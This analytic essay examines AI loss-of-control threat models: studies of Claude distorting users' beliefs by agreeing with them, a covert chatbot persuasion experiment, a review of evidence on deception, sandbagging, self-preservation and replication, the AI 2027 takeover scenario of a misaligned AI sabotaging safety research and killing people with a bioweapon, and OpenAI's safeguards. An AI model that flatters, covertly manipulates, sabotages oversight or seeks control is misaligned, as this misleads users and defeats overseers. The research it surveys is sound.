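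People who hope to use the idea still want a clearer definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies it to armed forces, where the deployer and the chain of command are unusually well defined, and concludes that even there researchers need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests tracking the same systems over time to detect a loss of human control early. A defence ministry could start with one decision, such as approving targets, and record how often officers reject the AI's recommendation, how long they take, and how well they choose when the system is switched off.

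## Two studies that measured part of a slow failure

Many accounts of gradual failure assume that people will hand their judgement over to AI, or that AI will quietly change what people think. In 2026 two research teams measured these effects, one in real chatbot conversations and the other in an experiment. Both teams had first narrowed a broad worry to something they could count.

### Counting distorted conversations

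For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma worked at Anthropic at the time, and two of his co-authors had helped write "Gradual Disempowerment". The new study concerns individual users rather than whole societies.

It counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they don't really feel that way, or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their position.

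A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower a patient even if the doctor never does so. The team also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

| What the AI could distort | Moderate | Severe | Share rated severe | Share with signs of actual distortion |
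|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude backs questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or makes things up | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

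Language models did the rating, so the researchers didn't have to read private conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the rates. For actual distortion of beliefs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.045 to 0.052 per cent. The ratings are a bigger source of doubt. More than 95 per cent of them were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. The first filter also wrongly excluded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

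If the rates are about right, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The rates vary widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. These figures are much higher than those in the table partly because they include moderate cases. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

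When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users' theories grew more elaborate. In another group, users asked for romantic messages and got complete scripts, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who sent Claude's messages regretted it at once and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

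### Ratings and the trend over time

The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so these all came from users who had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion also rose that summer but fell towards the end of the period.

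Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharp increase, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to them, because the rise took several months. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase, since the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects.

The trend might partly reflect who leaves a rating. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 30 have the potential to disempower the user and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model makes fewer mistakes and 300 of the complaints disappear, the 30 conversations make up 4.3 per cent of the ratings instead of 3 per cent, although nothing about them has changed.

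Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, whether it concerned beliefs, values or actions, and to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, and those users had often expressed regret. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so nobody knows whether the same users would have preferred a more challenging answer.

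These ratings matter because developers have long used human feedback to train chatbots. One common method is to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like, and then reward the chatbot for answers that score well. Sharma's team tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had the preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the answers overall. So this preference model didn't make the problem much worse, as the raw ratings might have, but it didn't reduce it either.

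### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people who haven't asked for its opinion.

The preregistered study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

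| | Shift in attitudes | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

If the three groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people. In a simple comparison of two groups that large, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce that difference, but a covert effect of 0.034 would still be hard to tell from zero. The open conversation's effect is more than eight times what chance typically produces.

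The large effect fits earlier research. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters across almost 19,000 conversations. They traced its advantage to how quickly it can produce large amounts of information. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it once it had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that must hide its purpose and wait for the right topic has less opportunity to use this advantage, which may be why covert argument had so little effect.

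The gap between the two effects would probably narrow over time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the same share of the 21 points lasted, about 8 or 9 points would be left, which is still far more than 1.

The covert result is a limited guide to what could happen outside the experiment. It is an average for everyone who got the altered chatbot, including anyone who seldom mentioned the policy. If the policy came up for only one person in ten and the chatbot moved those people by 10 points, the average would also be 1 point. The chatbot argued about a single economic policy, and people may be easier to sway on questions they have never considered. Eight weeks is short compared with the years that most accounts of gradual failure cover. A point every eight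 weeks would add up to 6.5 points in a year, but the total could stay at 1 if the effect wears off or levels out.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. Others have reached similar views from events outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now get highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of it working in real use. This lack of evidence tells us less than the experiment does, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points and would easily miss a 1-point shift. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence.

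### Both studies in the seven fields

| Field | *Who's in Charge?* | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer or threat actor | Anthropic, which intends no harm | Researchers, in the role of someone who secretly alters a chatbot |
| Decision domain | Users' judgements about facts, other people and what to do | Users' opinions on one economic policy |
| Asset | True beliefs, and judgements and actions that fit a person's own values | Political opinions free of hidden influence |
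| Pathway | The user asks for approval or instructions, Claude gives them, and the user builds on them | The topic comes up, the chatbot argues, and the user's opinion shifts |
| Failed safeguard or correction | User ratings, which favour these conversations | Not part of the test |
| Observable sign | The share of conversations at each level of severity | The difference in opinion between the groups |
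| Intervention point | Training, which Anthropic controls | The chatbot's hidden instructions, which its operator controls |

The first column lists a failed correction, though a small one. A developer that relied on thumbs-up ratings to find harmful conversations would miss many, because users like them. The developer could fix this by using a different measure. Sharma's team has published the instructions it gave its rating models so that other companies can try them.

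### What an account of gradual failure should change

Anyone describing a gradual failure can now cite evidence that people sometimes give up their judgement willingly. The ratings give some support to Davidson's assumption that customers will prefer AI that flatters them, at least in the short term and among one company's users.

The same study gives less support to the idea that individual distortions will add up to a loss of control over the economy. That would require distorted judgement in the work that decides which firms succeed, whereas the highest rates were in conversations about relationships. But the low rate for software is partly due to the study's definitions. The study rates help with technical tasks as "none" on its scale, and doesn't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see clearly or to act on their values. A company that let Claude make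 all its engineering decisions might barely affect the study's results. So the study can't show whether firms are handing over decisions in the way Critch describes.

The covert experiment should make people who write threat models more cautious about stories in which a chatbot company quietly changes what a whole country believes. Even the 1-point figure overstates what such a company could gain, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already thought. A company that favoured one side would want to change only its opponents' minds. If they made up half the country, a 1-point shift among them would raise overall support by half a point. That could decide a very close referendum, but it isn't a general loss of control over public opinion.

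In a more plausible version, people would seek out the influence. An author would then have to explain why voters would ask an AI what to think about politics, and why they would mostly ask systems that lean the same way. Some people already ask for political judgements. In one group of conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, Claude passed moral verdicts on public figures. The effect may also go beyond opinions, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds that conversations with AI have sizeable effects on political behaviour.

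Persuasion is still worth monitoring despite the covert result, although OpenAI has removed it from the risks that its safety framework tracks. A 21-point shift from one conversation is a reason to keep watching for services that get people to have such conversations.

### Why neither study measures institutions

*Who's in Charge?* defines empowerment so that even a prisoner can be empowered, provided they understand their situation and act on their own values. The definition deliberately excludes whether the world goes the way the person wants. This lets researchers measure empowerment from a transcript, but it leaves out most of what "Gradual Disempowerment" is about. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe that scenario as more permanent and structural.

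Robodebt shows how much this leaves out. Many people who disputed their debts knew they didn't owe the money and appealed, so they would have shown no distortion of beliefs, values or actions. The harm continued because Human Services didn't apply the rulings on their appeals to anyone else. A survey of public opinion would have missed this too, since a change in recipients' views about welfare policy would not have revealed what officials were telling the Ombudsman.

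Better data on individuals wouldn't solve the problem, because the same individual error rate can lead to very different error rates for institutions. Suppose a tribunal decides cases by a majority of three members, and bad advice from an AI assistant misleads each member in 10 per cent of cases. If the members use different assistants whose errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases. If all three use the same assistant and it misleads them in the same cases, the tribunal will be wrong in 10 per cent, but a study of individual members would find the same 10 per cent error rate in both situations.

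Institutions also produce data slowly. Sharma's team collected 1.5 million conversations in about a week, while the 32 months between the tribunal's ruling on Robodebt and the end of averaging gave only one observation of how long a correction takes.

### How much of the evidence is about gradual failure

Most research on loss of control has not studied slow failures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review by Risto Uuk and colleagues, assesses 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Some studies cover several properties, so the review contains 25 assessments. Three of the authors judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would apply outside the laboratory.

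| Property | Assessments | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure used for training) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
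| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal that worked in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible |

The review's overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so the verdict is out of date.

The verdict applies only to systems that seek power. The review leaves out what it calls passive loss of control, in which competition or trust leads people to delegate decisions until oversight becomes impractical. Uuk and colleagues chose power-seeking because it is harder to recover from a system that resists correction. That is a reasonable limit for a review, but it means the verdict isn't evidence for or against gradual failure.

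At most 4 of the 25 assessments are relevant to steps that gradual accounts share. Reward hacking resembles the start of Christiano's story, in which systems pursue a proxy instead of the real goal. Persuasion could matter in either kind of failure, but according to the review, the two persuasion studies it covered might not apply well outside their experimental settings. The covert experiment, which came too late for the review, was closer to ordinary use and found very little effect. None of the eight properties concerns whether a court, regulator or electorate can still correct a harmful system.

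Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to expect equally mature evidence for every kind of risk, because some risks have more complicated causes. They add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, since nobody can responsibly let an AI system copy itself across the internet to see whether it can. Gradual failure also has complicated causes, but researchers can safely study much of it, including how long an agency takes to obey a ruling and whether it applies the ruling to everyone affected.

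## AI 2027: what added detail gains and costs

In April 2025, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. *AI 2027* tells a story about losing control to AI that includes dates, organisations and individual decisions. It describes a fast takeover by AI systems with goals of their own rather than a gradual failure. Few accounts of losing control are this detailed, so it is a good case for assessing the value of detail.

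### The story

The main company is the fictional OpenBrain, which is ahead of its American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent. By early 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems do nearly all its coding, and China steals the weights of its best model. OpenBrain's systems then help build their successors, with each generation working faster than the last. In about a year, they go from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every mental task.

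Staff notice signs that the AI is misaligned (it has goals its makers didn't intend) and is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Management carries on, so someone resigns and leaks a memo to The New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only months behind.

In the ending the authors thought more likely, the committee votes to keep racing. The AI designs successors that share its goals, spreads through the government and runs an economy of robot factories. The United States and China agree to hand control to a jointly designed AI, without realising that both countries' systems are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

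| Field | What *AI 2027* gives |
|---|---|
| Deployer or threat actor | OpenBrain and later two governments deploy the AI, which is itself the threat actor |
| Decision domain | AI research, then most of government and the economy |
| Asset | Control over AI, and eventually human lives |
| Pathway | Automated coding, automated research, superintelligence, robot economy, bioweapon, all with dates |
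| Failed correction | A committee sees the warning signs but votes to continue because China is close behind |
| Observable sign | Dated figures for test scores, revenue, computing power and the speed of AI research |
| Intervention point | The committee's vote, and the security of the weights before the theft |

AI 2027 fills in all seven fields and is specific even about why correction fails. The committee has the power to stop what it is investigating, which the Ombudsman in Robodebt did not, but it decides not to because of a rival's progress.

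### Scoring the predictions

Because AI 2027 contains dates and numbers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could compare their story with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded in February that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. In July they raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
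| Leading company's annual revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| How far the leading company is ahead | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among top American companies |

The overall figure of 65 per cent depends on how the 15 individual predictions are averaged. A simple average gives 75 per cent, but seven of the predictions concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflects test scores and data centres. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves estimated that "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research, was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. One of them replied to the blog that the leading laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

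These scores mostly test how fast AI improves, and hardly test the most disputed part of the story, which is whether AI would turn on people. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that test scores and revenue get rigorous grades, while nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The story did predict that 2025 would bring no unprompted outburst as extreme as Sydney's, but this was hard to grade because a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" that year, partly at users' prompting.

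The authors' forecasts have moved both later and earlier since AI 2027 came out. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo gave AI an even chance of outperforming top experts at almost all mental work by 2028, and he later moved that date to about 2030. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but began using uplift and revenue to estimate them.

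The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the story. Their own model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

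Within a year, AI's contribution to research went from far behind AI 2027's scenario to ahead of it. The new estimate covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But if the scenario had been vaguer, nobody would have had a reason to be surprised by either result.

### What critics and officials did with it

Critics could attack particular assumptions. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland credits Peter Johnson and a critic called titotal with finding real problems in the model behind the dates, which the team then adjusted. He rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value. The team also found an error in a graph of the length of coding tasks AI could complete. Progress in 2025 was at 66 per cent of the pace in the faulty graph, but 104 per cent of the pace in a trajectory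 the model actually produced.

Another disagreement concerns whether one AI would end up in charge. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, described Guive Assadi's view that many AIs with different aims would trade with one another and respect human property. Each would expect better AIs to follow it, and so wouldn't want to set a precedent for taking property from the obsolete. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so this expectation might not last, and that if progress is fast, a few actors could settle the future at a single moment. Filan answered that AI might take a very long time to reach those limits. The discussion had narrowed from a general question about takeover to how long AIs would keep expecting better ones to overtake them.

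The story also gave other forecasters something to compare events against. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that helps track whether events are following an "AI 2027 worldview". Lifland was still disappointed that people wrote so few good alternative scenarios, although the team had offered prizes for them.

AI 2027's influence on policy is harder to establish. Some readers point to remarks by Vice President JD Vance, who treated a pause in AI development as conceivable, while others see no sign that the White House takes a pause seriously. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that there should be far more transparency about what happens inside AI companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic should spend perhaps 10 per cent of their computing power on AI research and development instead of about half.

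Both recommendations address steps in the story. One would help outsiders learn of warning signs, and the other would delay automated research. Neither depends on the stolen weights, the leaked memo or the bioweapon. Legislators heard the argument, but that doesn't show that the scenario changed what they did.

### How detail lowers probability and raises belief

If each step of a pathway is 80 per cent likely once the previous ones have happened, going from five steps to six cuts its chance from 33 per cent to 26. The general principle is the conjunction rule:

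P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The rule holds whether or not A and B are connected, because A happens in every case in which both happen.

Some of the details in *AI 2027* make the full scenario much less likely. The team had to choose what goals its AI would have, and Lifland recalls giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also thinks a misaligned AI is less than 50 per cent likely to kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. If the two details are independent, with probabilities of 15 and 50 per cent, only about 7.5 per cent of futures that match the rest of the story would match both.

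Readers tend to make the opposite mistake, judging a more detailed account to be more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more likely, because it includes only some bank tellers, but 85 per cent of the students chose it. Doctors made the same kind of error about patients' symptoms in 91 per cent of cases on average.

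Part of the Linda result may come from how people understand the word "probable", since the error becomes much rarer when researchers ask about frequencies. That explanation works less well for a 1982 experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

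| Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters, on diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (with an invasion of Poland) |
| Forecasters, on a 30% fall in American oil use | 0.22% | 0.36% (with a sharp rise in oil prices) |
| Students, on a flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | 3.1% (with a Californian earthquake) |

Adding the invasion made the prediction seem more than three times as likely, although it could only make the prediction harder to fulfil. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "a suspension without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first estimate, which is higher, raises the second.

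The details that make a danger feel real can also make people overestimate it. Lifland says the team chose a story partly because readers find one more compelling than an abstract argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, told readers to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so the team thought events would probably move more slowly. Many people still fixed on 2027, which Lifland attributes partly to the title.

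### Families of stories

According to Lifland, the *AI 2027* team tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. They filled in the rest with details they knew were improbable. On this reading, the scenario represents a family of similar stories, and a critic should ask how likely the whole family is.

This is a fair reply if *AI 2027* states in advance which stories belong to the family. A takeover in 2040 by a Chinese company's AI would resemble the scenario in some ways and differ in others. Deciding afterwards whether it counted would again leave *AI 2027* open to the complaint that nothing could prove it wrong.

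Choosing the most likely event at every point wouldn't produce a realistic story. Lifland imagines a 3 per cent chance each month that something very strange will happen. A writer who always picks the likelier option would never include such an event, but the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84 per cent.

Authors can also write several stories and add up their probabilities, provided that no two can happen together. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios underestimate the probability of outcomes that can come about in many individually unlikely ways. They still think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible.

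Writing out the details can also reveal a hidden assumption. Lifland's team tried for some time to write a good ending in which the world slowed down for much longer than a few months, but they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. They settled for an ending in which a few months happen to be enough, which Lifland regards as lucky. The team learned from this how much their good ending relied on alignment being quick to solve. Their failure isn't strong evidence that a long slowdown is impossible, because another team might have found a way.

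### One story against four variants

A fictional company is deciding whether to let an AI take over its research. There is a 50 per cent chance that it will, and if it does, a 40 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned, so the chance of both is 20 per cent. One of four outcomes then follows.

| Variant | Chance if the AI is misaligned | Overall chance | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see warning signs, but leaders carry on because a rival is close | 30% | 6% | An outside body that can order a halt |
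| Staff see warning signs, but leaders never hear about them | 15% | 3% | A protected way to report them |
| The AI hides the signs from everyone | 25% | 5% | Tests that don't rely on the AI's own reports |
| Leaders hear about the signs and stop | 30% | 6% | Nothing more |

The company loses control in the first three variants, so the total risk is 14 per cent. A more detailed story based on the first variant adds that the rival is close because it stole the company's weights, which is true in half of such cases, and that the leaders make their decision in the autumn, which is true in a third of those. This story has a chance of 6% × ½ × ⅓, or 1 per cent.

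The story accounts for only 1 point of the 14 per cent risk, so a reader who dismissed the danger because the story is so unlikely would overlook the other 13 points. Giving the story itself the full 14 per cent because it is convincing would repeat the forecasters' mistake.

The variants also help the company choose between remedies. Suppose better tests expose half of the signs that the AI would have hidden. That affects 2.5 points of risk, but leaders stop in only 30 of the 75 cases where staff see warning signs, so the tests cut the total risk by only 1 point, from 14 per cent to 13. An outside body that always ordered a halt in the first variant would cut it by 6 points. A vivid story about a deceptive AI might have led the company to spend everything on the tests.

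### Which details are worth including

A detail is worth including, even though it makes the story less likely, if changing it would change what someone measures or does. In the invented story, the theft of the weights halves the probability but gives the company a reason to improve its security. The autumn meeting cuts the probability to a third, but nobody would act differently if it took place in spring.

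By this test, the size of the leading company's lead is one of the most useful details in *AI 2027*, even though it seems to have been wrong. A company six months ahead could slow down for three months and stay in front, but a company two months ahead would need its competitors to slow down too. The order of events is also useful, because if automated coding leads to automated research, evaluators should measure how much AI speeds up research inside the companies. The name OpenBrain has no downside, since it stands for whichever company is ahead.

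The bioweapon is a less useful detail. Lifland thinks that once everyone defers to misaligned AI systems that run everything, the outcome no longer depends on the weapon. A health ministry that read the ending and stockpiled vaccines might be better prepared for an ordinary pandemic, but it wouldn't have dealt with the misaligned AI. It is harder to judge whether the scenario should specify the AI's exact goals. Specifying them lowers the scenario's probability more than almost any other detail does, but it would be worthwhile if researchers had a test that could tell one set of goals from another.

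## Company frameworks and laws: which risks are specific enough to count

AI companies and the legislators who regulate them can't test for every danger someone describes, so they need a rule for deciding which dangers are specific enough to act on. OpenAI, California and the European Union each adopted one in 2025, and the three rules apply quite differently to gradual failures.

### OpenAI's five criteria

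OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The company tests its most advanced models for three "Tracked Categories" of capability and keeps a threat model for each category: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model that reaches the "High" threshold in a category needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

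OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The table shows how these criteria apply to a scheme like Robodebt and to the much larger failure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A scheme like Robodebt | Economy-wide loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal pathway, enabled by frontier AI | Clear pathway, but no frontier AI | Passes, though only in general steps |
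| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for harm | Fails | Fails |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Fails | Passes if people can't meet basic needs |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could bring about with the tools of 2021 | Fails | Passes because of its scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Mostly fails | Passes only if correction no longer works |

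OpenAI notes that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria, so they aren't one company's invention.

The first criterion is fairly easy to meet, because nobody has to show that the pathway is likely. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework neglects unknown risks. A company can't identify a pathway for a danger that nobody has thought of, and more capable models may well create such dangers. But OpenAI can't learn from his objection what to test for, so it is a better argument for general precautions, such as watching everything a new model does, than for adding another category to the framework.

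Measurability is the hardest criterion for a gradual failure to meet. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon, and a model that does better on them is more dangerous. Suppose two countries use the same model to assess welfare claims. One requires an official to approve every refusal, while the other lets the model decide alone. The model gets the same test scores in both countries, but the second is much more exposed to such a failure. Counting unreviewed refusals would measure the difference, but it wouldn't test the model's capabilities.

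OpenAI has already interpreted this criterion broadly for self-improvement. One sign of its Critical threshold is that a model helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and that this pace lasts for several months. This indicator measures what happens in an organisation that uses the model. A similar indicator could be defined for a welfare agency. If a caseworker signed off 20 decisions a day before the agency adopted the model and now signs off 500, each decision gets less than a minute, and the human check is probably a formality.

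A gradual failure could easily do enough damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If it cost 100 million households $1,000 a year each, the damage would reach $100 billion in the first year. But the definition covers only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It excludes what "Gradual Disempowerment" calls relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while losing their say over how society works.

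OpenAI's "net new" criterion resembles the complaint that slow-failure stories describe ordinary social problems. An outcome meets it only if nobody could have brought it about at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme fails because it needed only simple arithmetic. A larger failure, such as one caused by replacing most of a government's officials with AI, could still pass because no government could have replaced them in 2021.

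The last criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow failure meets it only if it is irremediable. Robodebt was mostly remediable, since the government repaid people, although nobody could undo the suicides. Whether a larger failure is irremediable depends on whether courts, elections and markets can still reverse it, which most accounts don't specify. The criterion also concerns the final outcome, so a company that applied it strictly would ignore years of reparable harm on the way.

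### A place for unfinished threat models

The framework does have a place for threats that don't yet qualify. OpenAI calls them "Research Categories", and in 2025 it listed five:

- long-range autonomy, meaning a model that can carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use
- autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources
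- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that watch it
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these risks, invest in ways to measure them, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Not all of these risks are vague. OpenAI put nuclear weapons in this group partly because it can't fully study them outside a classified setting.

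A Research Category can affect decisions before its threat model is finished. For example, if OpenAI suspects a model of sandbagging, it can assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true capabilities. This is a sensible answer to the vagueness objection, because researchers give an incomplete threat model some attention and take a modest precaution while they work on it.

Gradual failure isn't on the list and would fit awkwardly there, because every entry is something a model can do, whereas gradual failure also depends on what organisations let models do. OpenAI could study which capabilities lead organisations to drop human review, but it would need those organisations' records to find out whether they had dropped it.

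### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI used to track persuasion as well, but removed it in the 2025 version. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now relies on other measures, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

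The first reason has held up reasonably well, since covert argument changed people's views little in the eight-week experiment. The second is more troubling as a general rule. Google DeepMind gave much the same reason for leaving structural risks out of its safety plan. If every developer leaves societal problems to society, someone outside the companies has to address them, and a framework doesn't identify who.

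Google DeepMind made the opposite decision on persuasion within five months. In September 2025, it added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. That threshold still concerns people who misuse a powerful model, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that gradually distorts its users' beliefs by agreeing with them, the pattern Sharma's team mostly found.

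### What a precise threshold achieved

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rules to a forthcoming model, Astra, when preliminary evidence suggested that it could meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A model meets this threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

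Citing this evidence and the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of those uses. No company has accepted a similar delay and expense because of any of the slow-failure stories.

But the framework didn't give OpenAI a complete plan. It required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified them. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it didn't announce that it would "evolve" the document until August, after the evidence about Astra had arrived.

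The new version seems to be taking a while. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety report that OpenAI published with its November models. In that report, OpenAI still rates the models on the three categories from 2025. It judged that both reach Critical for cybersecurity and released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a detailed threat model may not be enough. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke in. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, and said that for AI, "you should expect the unexpected."

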